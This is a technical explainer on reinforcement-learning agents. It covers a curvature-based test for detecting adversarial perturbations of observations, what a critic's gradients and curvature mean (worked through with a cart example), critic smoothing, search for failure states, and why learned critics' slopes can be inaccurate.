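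The test flags an observation when $|R-\bar R|>t\,\sigma_R$, where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the remainder $R$ over an undisturbed baseline run. The analyst chooses $t$ to give an acceptable false alarm rate on that run, which requires no examples of perturbed observations.

### Why a perturbation might leave a trace

The theoretical argument concerns the way in which perturbations come about. Someone who wants the policy to choose a different action searches near the original observation $s_0$ for a point where the cost of that other action is low. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen model the search as minimising

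$$f(s)=J(s,\tau)+D(s),$$

where $\tau$ now represents the other action and $D$ penalises distance from $s_0$. At a local minimum, $f$ cannot curve downwards in any direction. If the penalty's own curvature is at most $c$, the curvature of $J$ must be at least $-c$ in every direction, since otherwise the sum would be negative somewhere. With $D(s)=\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert s-s_0\rVert^2$, for example, the penalty has curvature $c$ in all directions. The proposition therefore sets a floor for the curvature at a perturbed observation.

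The proposition sets no upper limit on curvature at undisturbed observations, but the test works only if curvature differs between perturbed and undisturbed observations. The argument for expecting lower curvature at undisturbed observations is informal. Training adjusts the network's weights across all the states the agent visits, not the individual observations, so it has no particular tendency to eliminate downward curvature there. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also acknowledge that real perturbation methods minimise other functions and do not always reach a local minimum. They treat the proposition as a qualitative prediction, and in their experiments the remainder was higher at perturbed observations, as predicted.

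### A two-action example

A policy with one input $s$ and two actions illustrates what the remainder depends on. The logit of the first action exceeds that of the second by $z=2s$. When $z$ is positive, the greedy action has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the cost is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the cost with respect to $s$ is $-2(1-p)$, and its second derivative is $4p(1-p)$.

At $z=0$, the two actions tie, the cost is 0.6931 and the slope is −1. Moving $s$ from 0 to −0.1 raises the cost to 0.7981. The gradient predicts 0.7931, so the remainder is 0.0050. At $z=5$, where the policy gives the greedy action a probability of 99.3%, the same calculation gives a remainder of 0.00014.

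| Logit gap $z$ | Probability of greedy action | Remainder, fixed step of 0.1 | Remainder, step of 0.01 divided by the size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.0022 | 0.00038 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.00014 | 0.013 |

With a fixed step, the remainder is roughly $0.02\,p(1-p)$. For a linear policy it therefore measures little more than how close the decision is to a tie, which the action probabilities already show.

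The last column uses the step formula that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen print, $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J)/\lVert\nabla J\rVert_2$. Saturation makes the gradient small wherever the policy is confident, so dividing by the gradient's length makes the step longer there. At $z=5$ the step is 0.75 instead of 0.01. For short steps the remainder is now about $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\cdot\tfrac{p}{1-p}$, which grows with confidence, so the ranking reverses. Two implementations that differ only in this division could therefore flag opposite kinds of observation, and a remainder is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

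### Where curvature comes from in a ReLU network

The hidden units of a policy network are usually rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of observations into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the observation. The logits therefore have zero curvature almost everywhere, so all the curvature of the output probabilities there comes from the softmax. *TASTE* (2026) points this out and uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs to a classifier.

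Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the exact matrix for the cross-entropy cost:

$$H=W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)W^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the list of output probabilities and each column of $W$ is the gradient of one logit. They proved that $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, which means that the cost never curves downwards inside a region. With two actions, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{p}{1-p}\,gg^{\top}$, where $p$ is now the probability of the greedy action and $g$ is the gradient of the cost. The gradient and one probability then determine the curvature completely.

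With more actions, $H$ can contain additional information. Singla and colleagues showed that this information disappears when there are very many classes and the classifier is almost certain, because the only substantial curvature is along the gradient. They compared first- and second-order saliency maps on 1,000 images for a 1,000-class classifier. The maps were similar when the classifier was confident and could differ considerably when it was not. The theorem assumes very many classes, so it does not apply directly to Atari games, which have at most 18 actions, but it is another reason to expect curvature to add the most information when a decision is close.

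Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that remainders at undisturbed observations were mostly negative. This is a problem for the theory behind the fragility test, because a step that stays inside one linear region cannot produce a negative remainder. The steps probably cross from one region into another. As *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) notes, the cost of a ReLU network can have no downward curvature at almost every point and still not be convex, because its slope changes abruptly where a unit switches on or off.

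We can add such a switch to the example by using a ReLU to hold the gap at $z=1.9$ whenever $s$ is below 0.95. At $s=1$, the cost, slope and second derivative are unchanged. But a step of −0.1 now raises the cost to only 0.139, below the first-order prediction of 0.151. The remainder is −0.011, compared with +0.0022 without the switch, so it has the opposite sign and is five times as large.

If the Atari agents used ReLUs, as such agents normally do, the proposition about curvature cannot explain why the test works, because the exact second derivatives satisfy its bound at almost every observation, perturbed or not. The difference between perturbed and unperturbed observations must come from kinks within one step's length of the observation. A version of the argument for finite steps might still hold, but what the test measures would then depend partly on the step length.

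### Detection rates in Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen compared both of their tests with an earlier detector that Roth and colleagues designed for image classifiers. They used agents trained with a variant of DQN on seven Atari games, and perturbed the observations with six standard methods. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unperturbed observations. The table gives the range of detection rates across the games.

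| Perturbations | Second-order test | First-order test | Earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the standard methods | 86–100% | 27–99.7% | 23–93% |
| The other two, which the tests found hardest to detect | 69–99% | 12–79% | 0.4–21% |
| Designed to evade the earlier detector | 86–99% | – | 0.6–1.6% |
| Designed to evade the test in that column | 38–85% | 10–62% | – |

The second-order test, which subtracts the gradient's prediction, had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and standard perturbation method. Its advantage was largest for the two difficult methods. In Robotank, for example, it detected 71% of the perturbations from one of these methods, while the first-order test detected 12%.

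The last row is more informative about security. When the researchers designed perturbations specifically to keep the remainder normal, the detection rate fell to 38% in Seaquest and 45% in Alien. Perturbations that were harder to detect changed the agent's decisions less often. When choosing the strongest evasive perturbations, the researchers considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the effect on the agent's performance, so an adversary who would settle for less damage might be detected even less often.

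All these tests involve deliberate perturbations. Faults such as a dirty lens or a drifting sensor do not come from a search for a local minimum, so the theoretical argument does not apply to them, and an engineer cannot use the detection rates to estimate how often the test would detect them.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step raises about ten alarms over 1,000 steps even if nothing is wrong. If ten of those steps are disturbed and the detector finds 71% of them, the operator receives about seven true alarms and ten false ones, so most alarms are false. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces the expected number of false alarms to one, but the detector will then miss more of the disturbed steps.

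Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If alarms were independent, a pair would occur by chance about once in 10,000 steps. But successive frames of a game look alike, so one false alarm often follows another, and the reduction is smaller. Measuring it requires testing the rule on undisturbed episodes.

A threshold set in standard deviations can also mislead. If the remainders followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations would flag 1% of them. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, that threshold is guaranteed only to flag no more than 15%, and a guarantee of 1% requires ten standard deviations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen avoid this problem by choosing the threshold by the share of baseline observations it flags. But a baseline run of 1,000 steps contains only ten observations beyond a 1% threshold, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.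 The run must also include the situations the agent will meet later, or the detector will flag situations that are new but harmless. Shefin and colleagues, who use the remainder to monitor each agent in a team, list sensitivity to thresholds as a limitation of their method.

### Directions that stay unstable over an episode

An alarm shows when a decision is fragile, but not which part of the observation makes it so. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) addresses this by combining gradients of the commitment cost from many observations. If the agent learns Q-values, its action probabilities are a softmax of those values, and the gradient approximates the direction in which a small step most increases the preference for another action over the current one.

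For observations $s_1,\dots,s_n$ with cost gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$, the method finds the direction $z$ of length one that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z\cdot g_i)^2 = z^{\top}M z,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

The answer is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue. It has one entry for each pixel, so an analyst can display it as a picture. For example, with two pixels and the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the first pixel alone scores (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, the maximum, and the second pixel alone scores 0.5. Squaring gives long gradients extra weight, so observations near a tie dominate this picture even more than they dominate an average of saliency maps.

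To compare two sets of observations, Korkmaz takes the main direction of the first set, scores it on the second, and divides by the highest possible score on that second set. If the second pixel were the main direction of some other set, its quotient in the example would be 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. A quotient of 1 means the direction is equally good for both sets.

Even two undisturbed sets of episodes from the same policy do not always agree. Their quotient was 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong, so a low value in Pong may reflect ordinary variation between episodes. Blurring the screen reduced the quotient to 0.27 in Freeway and 0.08 in Pong, while compression artefacts left it at 0.49 in Pong, the same as without disturbance. Different kinds of disturbance therefore expose different weaknesses, and a picture made from clean episodes may not show where a policy is fragile under blur.

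### Robust training moves the weak points

Robust training methods add a penalty whenever a slightly altered observation could change the preferred action. Korkmaz found that policies trained this way still had unstable directions, concentrated on different pixels from those of ordinary policies. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more from step to step than it did for ordinary policies. The plots show standardised gradients, so they compare how uneven the sensitivity is, and a robustly trained policy could have taller spikes and still be less sensitive on average. If its remainder is as uneven as its gradient, the standard deviation from the baseline run will be larger, and the fragility test will need a separate threshold for that policy.

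A policy can have many sensitive directions, so two policies can differ in their most sensitive one and still share others that do serious damage. The finding of different directions can therefore be true alongside an earlier result that seems to conflict with it. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation at a single observation of an ordinary policy and added it, unchanged, to every observation of a robustly trained one. On a scale where 1 is the loss from always choosing the worst action, the robust policies lost 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. They lost at most 0.06 under random noise of similar size.

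The 2022 experiments also show that a changed decision is a poor guide to performance. In JamesBond, an ordinary agent lost only 0.10 when it received a new perturbation at every step, but 0.61 when it received the same perturbation at every step. The repeated perturbation kept pushing the agent towards a single action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The commitment cost can't be used to distinguish a series of harmless changes from one that ends the game.

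Ordinary changes to the picture can be as damaging as optimised perturbations. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, rotated the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees and measured a loss of 0.997, against 0.982 for an optimised perturbation. Robustly trained policies were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several such changes. Resistance to the perturbations used in training is therefore poor evidence that a policy will withstand a slight shift of the camera.

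The latest follow-up, *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026), concerns the values behind the decisions. Korkmaz had agents take either their second-ranked or their lowest-ranked action in a random share of states, and averaged the normalised loss over shares from 0 to 100%.

| | Robust policy, second-ranked action | Robust policy, lowest-ranked action | Ordinary policy, second-ranked action | Ordinary policy, lowest-ranked action |
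|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| RoadRunner | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Freeway | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

In all three games, the action that the robustly trained policies ranked second-best did more harm than the one they ranked worst. The ordinary policies ranked the two correctly, though only barely in Freeway. The robustly trained policies also assigned higher Q-values to their preferred actions than the ordinary policies did, while earning similar scores.

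The penalty in robust training shrinks as the gap between the preferred action's Q-value and the others grows, so training can widen the gap even when the real difference in return is small. The softmax turns a wider gap into a lower commitment cost and, with a fixed step, a smaller Taylor remainder. A robustly trained policy can therefore look stable on both measures even when its Q-value estimates for the other actions are wrong.

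## What the critic's derivatives mean

The commitment cost contains no reward, so a test built on it can't show whether a fragile decision matters. The critic's derivatives can, because they measure changes in return. They are easiest to interpret when the critic is exact. A learned critic is not, and its slopes can be wrong even where its values are nearly right.

Suppose a cart on a track has to return to a mark. Its position relative to the mark is $s$, and an action $a$ moves it to $s+a$. Each step has a cost of $s^2+a^2$, with no discount, and the return is the negative of the total cost. Control engineers usually work with the cost itself. Q is a cost in this example too, so a lower Q is better and its derivatives have the opposite sign to those of the return.

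If the lowest achievable total cost from $s$ has the form $V(s)=ps^2$, then $Q(s,a)=s^2+a^2+p(s+a)^2$. The best action is $-\tfrac{p}{1+p}s$, and substituting it into Q gives $p=1+\tfrac{p}{1+p}$, or $p^2=p+1$. The positive solution is 1.618, so

$$V(s)=1.618\,s^2,\qquad a^*(s)=-0.618\,s,\qquad Q(s,a)=s^2+a^2+1.618\,(s+a)^2 .$$

From $s=2$, the best first move is −1.236, which takes the cart to 0.764, and the total cost is 6.472.

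### The state gradient is a price

The state gradient of V is $3.236\,s$. At $s=2$ it is 6.472, so starting 0.1 further away should increase V by about 0.647. The exact increase is 0.663, because V is curved.

In optimal control, this quantity is called the costate. Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that an optimal trajectory must satisfy, treats the system's dynamics as a constraint, and the costate is the multiplier on that constraint. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) explains that the costate equals the gradient of the optimal V along an optimal trajectory, wherever V is differentiable.

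For the cart, the costate $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda_t=2s_t+\lambda_{t+1}$. If the later actions stay the same, a small displacement now shifts every later position equally and adds $2s_t$ to the cost at each step, per unit of displacement. Starting from position 2, these terms are 4, 1.528, 0.584 and so on, which sum to 6.472. The first step accounts for about 62% of the added cost. The cart would actually adjust its later actions, but when those actions are already optimal, small adjustments do not change the cost to first order.

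An ordinary critic outputs a value, and backpropagation then gives its slope. Dual heuristic programming, which Paul Werbos described in 1992, instead trains a critic to output the slope. *The Importance of Clipping in Neurocontrol by Direct Gradient Descent* (2013) contrasts this vector critic, which has one output per state variable, with a scalar critic that outputs V. The training target is the derivative of one step's cost plus the next step's discounted cost-to-go. *The Voltage Regulation of Boost Converters Using Dual Heuristic Programming* (2020) writes out the chain rule for the second part. The current state affects the next state both directly and through the controller's response, so the method needs derivatives of the system's dynamics as well as of the controller. At $s=2$, the cart's target is

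$$\underbrace{4+2(-1.236)(-0.618)}_{\text{this step's cost}}+\underbrace{2.472\,(1-0.618)}_{\text{later costs}}=6.472,$$

the same price as before.

Leeftink and colleagues trained agents with memory by adding an objective to PPO that makes a linear function of the policy's memory match the critic's gradient with respect to the observation. They tested this on a simulated system with two state variables, only one of which the agent could observe, and computed the optimal costates numerically. A linear function of the true state explained 87% of the variance in those costates. When a GRU, a common recurrent network, was trained on reward alone, a linear function of its memory also explained 87%. The extra objective raised this to 95%. The training target came from a learned critic and the test used the optimal costates, so the critic's gradient must have carried useful information about them,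 at least in this small system.

The extra objective also raised returns on two simulated humanoid robots. Leeftink and colleagues caution that V may not be differentiable everywhere. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, V can have a kink where the two routes are equally good. V has no single derivative at that point, and its slope on one side can't be used to infer its slope on the other.

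### The action gradient is zero at the best action

The action gradient of Q in the example is $2a+3.236(s+a)$. If the cart at $s=2$ moves −1 instead of the optimal −1.236, the gradient is 1.236, so moving slightly further towards the mark would save 1.236 per unit of movement. Moving an extra 0.1 saves 0.097, less than the predicted 0.124, because the slope flattens as the action approaches the best one. These figures assume that only this action changes and all later actions are optimal.

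The action gradient therefore suggests how to correct an action. *GUARD* (2026) uses it to steer a robot hand during operation. It trains a Q-function partly on a score of how unusual the policy's inputs are, then moves the actions along the gradient of Q. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about explanation, and searches for alternative actions as close as possible to those the agent took.

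When the best action is inside the permitted range, the critic's first derivative with respect to the agent's action is zero there, so it doesn't measure how much that action matters. At $s=2$, the derivative's two terms are −2.472 and +2.472, which cancel. They also cancel at $s=0.01$ and $s=100$, although a wrong move could do far more harm at $s=100$. For a perfectly trained cart, a chart of this derivative over an episode would be a flat line at zero.

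### Curvature gives the cost of an error

The second derivative of Q with respect to the action is $2+3.236=5.236$, so an action that differs from the best one by $e$ adds $\tfrac12\times5.236\,e^2=2.618\,e^2$ to the cost. If the cart at $s=2$ fails to move, its error is 1.236 and the extra cost is 4, which matches the difference between $Q(2,0)=10.472$ and $V(2)=6.472$. If every action has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the long-run average cost per step is $2.618\,\sigma^2$.

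Suppose the cart also has a fan, and a fan speed $b$ adds $0.01(b-3)^2$ to the cost. At the optimum, both action gradients are zero, but the curvature is 5.236 for the movement and 0.02 for the fan speed. An error of 0.5 in the movement adds 0.65 to the cost, while the same error in the fan speed adds 0.0025. Curvatures also depend on the actions' units, so an engineer should multiply half the curvature by the square of a realistic error before comparing actions.

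With several actions, the extra cost near the optimum is $\tfrac12 e^\top H e$, where $e$ is the vector of action errors and $H$ is the action Hessian. The off-diagonal entries of $H$ show whether errors in two actions compound or cancel. For example, if two motors push the same cart, errors in the same direction add up, but equal and opposite errors leave its position unchanged. The two actions may also belong to different agents in a team.

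### Limits, discrete choices and unfinished training

When the best action is at a limit, the first derivative does measure importance. If the cart can move at most 1 unit per step, its best action at $s=2$ is −1. The action gradient there is 1.236, which is the rate at which the cost would fall if the limit were raised slightly. Moving 0.1 too little raises the cost by 0.150, of which 0.124 comes from the gradient and 0.026 from the curvature.

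When the actions are discrete, the gap in Q between them replaces the curvature. Suppose the cart's first move must be −2, −1 or 0, and later moves are free. The costs are 8, 6.618 and 10.472 respectively, so the gap between the best move, −1, and the second-best, −2, is 1.382. A slope between −1 and 0 would describe moves that the cart cannot make.

Finally, training may stop before the policy is optimal. If the cart always moves $-0.5\,s$, each step costs $1.25\,s^2$ and halves the distance, so the exact cost-to-go is $1.667\,s^2$. At $s=2$ the action gradient is now 1.333, which measures room for improvement. In such an agent, a large gradient may mean that the action matters a lot or that the policy is far from the best action, and the gradient alone is not enough to tell which.

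Unfinished training also makes the term "state gradient" ambiguous. The slope of V at $s=2$ is 6.667, but the slope of Q with the action held at −1 is 7.333. The difference is the action gradient times the policy's slope, 1.333 × (−0.5). At an interior optimum the action gradient is zero, so the two state gradients are equal.

### How the critic's shape determines the policy's sensitivity

The best action satisfies $\nabla_aQ(s,a^*(s))=0$ at every state. When the state changes a little, the action has to change just enough to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $s$ gives the implicit function theorem's formula for the policy's slope,

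$$\nabla_s a^*(s)=-\left[\nabla^2_{aa}Q\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{sa}Q .$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{sa}Q$ measures how fast the action gradient changes with the state. For the cart it is 3.236. Dividing it by $\nabla^2_{aa}Q = 5.236$ and changing the sign gives −0.618, the slope of the best policy. For the half-trained cart, the same formula gives −0.625, but the policy's actual slope is −0.5. Such a mismatch can show that the policy has not yet been fully optimized against its critic.

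The formula separates two reasons for a large input gradient of the policy. A change in state may call for a different action, which makes the mixed derivative large. Or Q may be so flat in the action that even a slight tilt moves its optimum a long way, in which case the action can vary widely with little loss of value. If a sensor misreads the state by $\delta$, the resulting action error lowers the value by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^2$ times the squared mixed derivative divided by the curvature. For the cart, this loss is exactly $\delta^2$. Misreading the position by 0.1 lowers the value by 0.01, whereas a real displacement of 0.1 at $s=2$ lowers it by 0.663. The state gradient measures the effect of a real change in state, so it would greatly overstate the harm from this faulty sensor.

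In *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) use the formula to explain why trained controllers often produce jerky actions that wear out motors. If the mixed derivative is at most $M$ and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every action direction, the slope of the best policy is at most $M/\mu$. They propose making actions smoother by changing the critic instead of the policy.

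The PAVE method adds three penalties to the critic's training. The first penalizes changes in the action gradient when a little noise is added to the state, the second penalizes changes in the action gradient between consecutive steps, and the third penalizes too little curvature of Q in the action. All the networks use a smooth alternative to the ReLU, because a ReLU critic's action Hessian would be zero almost everywhere.

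The researchers trained agents on six simulated tasks with five random seeds. The table shows results for TD3, a successor to DDPG, with the standard critic first and PAVE second. These critics predict return, so their output must curve downward around a best action.

| Task | Visited points with downward curvature in every action direction | Largest mixed derivative | Oscillation of actions | Return |
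|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 35% → 84% | 990 → 151 | 1.81 → 0.54 | 228 → 265 |
| Pendulum | 47% → 99.5% | 447 → 210 | 1.59 → 0.35 | −169 → −168 |
| Reacher | 100% → 99% | 16 → 26 | 0.053 → 0.039 | −3.55 → −4.02 |
| Ant | 17% → 66% | 8,067 → 5,962 | 2.04 → 1.77 | 4,299 → 4,649 |
| Hopper | 26% → 86% | 8,831 → 934 | 2.72 → 0.95 | 3,056 → 3,305 |
| Walker | 14% → 64% | 1,923 → 643 | 1.99 → 1.27 | 4,834 → 5,563 |

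The penalties apply only to the critic, so the smoother actions are good evidence that the critic's shape affects the policy. In Pendulum, the action gradient reversed direction between consecutive steps 25.4% of the time with the standard critic and 2.3% with PAVE. In Walker, the first two penalties alone reduced the oscillation to 1.50 but lowered the return to 4,648. Adding the curvature penalty improved both, as one would expect if the other penalties had been flattening Q.

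Lee and colleagues call the critic's geometry the primary source of jerky actions, but their comparisons weaken this claim. GRAD, an earlier method that penalises jerky actions directly, reduced the oscillation in Walker to 1.37 with almost no loss of return. Yet the critic's largest mixed derivative was still 1,990, and the critic curved downwards in every action direction at only 16% of points. The policy is a separate network and does not have to follow every change in the critic's optimal action. When the researchers repeated the tests with SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, a different policy-side method produced smoother actions than PAVE in Ant, Hopper and Walker, though its return was lower than PAVE's in Hopper and Walker.

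With standard critics, the formula's curvature condition failed at more than half of the visited points in five of the six tasks (first column of the table). This also limits the formula's use for diagnosis, so an analyst should check the curvature at each point before using the formula there.

A small mixed derivative is not always desirable either, although Lee and colleagues describe the mixed derivative as noise sensitivity. In the cart example, it makes the best action depend on the cart's position, and without it the cart would make the same move everywhere.

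### Searching for states in which an agent will fail

Gradients can also be used to generate new states to examine. The simplest method is to change a state step by step in the direction that lowers the predicted return. For the cart, this search would never end, because the predicted return keeps falling with distance. For an agent that plays from images, the search usually produces meaningless images. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried several standard ways of keeping such images realistic, and all of them failed.

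They therefore trained a generator on 10,000 frames of the agent's own play to compress a game frame into 100 numbers and reconstruct the frame from them. An ordinary generator tends to leave out small objects such as the ball in Pong, so they gave more weight to pixels with high saliency and penalised reconstructions that changed the agent's outputs. A Pong agent that scored 14 on real frames scored −8 on an ordinary generator's reconstructions and 14 on theirs. In Q*bert, the score still fell from 64 to 31 on their reconstructions, so some information was missing from them.

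The search then adjusts the description by gradient descent, with a penalty for unusual values. One target is a low Q-value for even the best action, which produces states where every action looks bad. Another is a wide gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which produces states where the choice of action is critical.

For the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers picked an action and generated states in which the agent gave it a high value. Whichever action they picked, many of these states showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, even though surfacing was then the only sensible action. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

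Generated states also pointed to a blind spot in a driving agent trained among careful pedestrians. The analysts noticed that the low-value states included cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with people. In a test with distracted pedestrians, the agent ran people over. The missing collisions are weaker evidence than the test, because the generator had learned from an environment where people rarely stepped in front of cars and might not have been able to produce such a scene. A search for low predicted returns also finds only dangers that the critic already associates with low returns.

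Later methods generate a modified frame in which the agent would choose a different action. Saulières shows one such frame for Ms. Pac-Man in which the player's character has disappeared, so it is useless for explaining her movements. A more recent method kept her at least partly visible.

Software testers avoid this problem by searching over the simulator's settings instead of its images. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained a classifier on records of the settings where an agent failed or succeeded during training. Their tool, Indago, uses the classifier's input gradients to decide which settings to change, then runs the agent only where the predicted chance of failure is high. Validity rules exclude impossible tests, such as a parking task whose target space is already occupied. Indago found 50% more failures than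 a method that samples many settings and picks the most promising. Because Indago differentiates a failure predictor, its results do not depend on the agent's critic.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) replaced the classifier with a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. It generates several possible episodes for each setting and averages their predicted chances of failure. With the same number of simulator runs, the best combinations of DreamTest and a search algorithm found 29% more new failures than the strongest alternative in the parking task, 22% more in the humanoid task and 79% more in the driving task.

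Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier evaluations, which had used outcomes recorded while the agent was still learning. When they reran the parking settings with the final agent, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Many of the recorded failures therefore came from weaknesses that the agent later overcame.

World models can also miss failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes robot world models whose predictions do not distinguish action sequences that succeed from those that fail. Running the suggested tests in a simulator exposes false alarms, but it cannot find failures that the model ranked too low for anyone to test.

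## When a learned critic's derivatives are wrong

A learned critic can have accurate values and useless slopes because ordinary training fits only the values.

### A small ripple in the value

Suppose the cart's critic has learned the exact Q plus an error of $0.01\sin(100a)$. The value is wrong by at most 0.01, but each differentiation multiplies the maximum error by 100, so the slope can be wrong by up to 1 and the curvature by up to 100. The numbers at $s=2$ and the best action, −1.236, are as follows.

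| | True Q | Learned Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 6.472 | 6.481 |
| Action gradient | 0 | −0.47 |
| Curvature in the action | 5.24 | −83 |

The predicted cost is off by about 0.1%, but the negative curvature makes the best action look like a local peak in cost. The ripple also creates about six valleys near the true minimum. A policy that follows the slope downhill could settle in one of them almost 0.2 away from the best action, raising the cost by as much as 0.1. Picking the action with the lowest predicted cost would raise it by at most 0.02, because comparing values doesn't amplify the error.

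The reverse can also happen. Adding 50 to every prediction ruins the values and leaves all the derivatives intact. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, proved a bound that depends only on the slopes. If $\hat Q$ is the learned critic and $\hat\nabla_\theta J$ the policy gradient computed from it, then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J-\hat\nabla_\theta J\rVert\;\le\;\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_s\bigl\lVert\nabla_aQ(s,a)-\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\bigr\rVert_{a=\mu(s)},$$

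where $J$ is the expected return and $L$ limits how fast the policy's actions change with its weights. The error in the critic's value does not appear.

Policy training can also steer the agent towards the critic's errors. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an aggressive actor may exploit large, spurious gradients in the critic. Training moves the policy until the critic's action gradient is close to zero, even if the true gradient is not. A small action gradient in a trained agent therefore shows that the policy has converged with respect to its critic, but not that the action is good.

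### What recorded episodes leave undetermined

Some errors remain even with unlimited data. Recordings of the half-trained cart, which always moves $-0.5\,s$, contain only one action for each position, so many critics fit them equally well. The table compares three such critics at $s=2$ and $a=-1$.

| Critic | Predicted cost | Action gradient | State gradient, action held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
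| True: $s^2+a^2+1.667(s+a)^2$ | 6.667 | 1.333 | 7.333 |
| Ignores the action: $1.667\,s^2$ | 6.667 | 0 | 6.667 |
| Ignores the state: $6.667\,a^2$ | 6.667 | −13.333 | 0 |

All three predict the right cost at every step the cart can record, so neither more episodes from the same policy nor a test on held-out episodes would distinguish them. The data determine only the combined effect of moving along the policy, which is the state gradient plus −0.5 times the action gradient and equals 6.667 in every row. How a network divides this sum between state and action depends on its architecture, initial weights and training procedure.

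Random variation in the actions solves this identification problem in principle, but it can require a lot of data. Suppose the cart's actions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the total cost of an episode varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the action gradient at one state to within about 0.1 then takes roughly 10,000 recorded visits to that state. A network can pool information from similar states, but this assumes that Q has a similar shape at those states.

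A probe critic, such as the one that Shefin and colleagues fitted for teams of agents, is especially likely to have wrong derivatives, because engineers often switch off exploration before they record a finished agent. If the policy is deterministic, the recordings then have the same problem as the cart's. A policy that still samples its actions provides better data, but if it gives one action a probability of 99%, 1,000 steps contain only about ten examples of other actions. Where it is safe, the engineer can record extra episodes with small random changes to the actions before fitting the critic.

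State gradients have a similar weakness. If a walking robot's knees always bend in a fixed rhythm, its recordings cannot show how V would change if only one knee bent.

### How accurate critics are in practice

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the accuracy of critics in agents trained with PPO and the related algorithm TRPO on simulated walking tasks. On held-out data, the critics came close to their training targets but missed the true values by about 50%. The target is the critic's own earlier estimate plus an estimated advantage, so a critic can match its target while both are wrong.

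A 50% error in a critic's values doesn't determine the error in its slopes. If a critic predicts half the true value everywhere, its slopes are also half the true slopes, so they still rank the inputs correctly. If the percentage error varies from state to state, the slopes can have any size or sign.

The study also tested the gradient that trains the policy's weights. The researchers estimated it from 2,000 steps of experience, the usual amount, and compared its direction with that of a reference gradient computed from ten million steps. On the humanoid task, the two directions agreed poorly and were sometimes unrelated or even partly opposed. Agreement worsened during training, although the agents kept improving. The disagreement comes mainly from sampling noise, and the test did not measure $\nabla_aQ$, because PPO's critic has no action gradient. Still, the result shows that an agent's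 success is poor evidence that the gradients used in its training were accurate.

Part of the error in value may come from training the critic too little. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, ran PPO on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, with far fewer updates by using the whole batch of experience for each update instead of splitting it into small pieces. The value error grew large, and PPO failed to find a good policy. When they gave a plain policy gradient algorithm more value updates per round, it matched or beat PPO on the standard control benchmarks. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) addresses another problem, that value networks get stuck in local optima, by searching among perturbed copies of the network for a better fit. An analyst can easily freeze the policy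 and train the critic for longer. This should improve the values, but it can't supply information about actions that the agent never took.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski compared critics' action gradients with the true gradients along each trajectory, which they obtained from a differentiable simulator. They fixed a randomly initialised policy for Pendulum, a small task in which the agent swings up a pole, and trained one critic in the standard way and another to match gradients. The gradient-matching critic became steadily more accurate over training, while the standard critic failed completely to predict the gradient. The experiment covers one simple task with four runs. The identification problem may explain much of the failure, because in the algorithm as printed, critics learn from the policy's own action at each state, with little or no variation around it.

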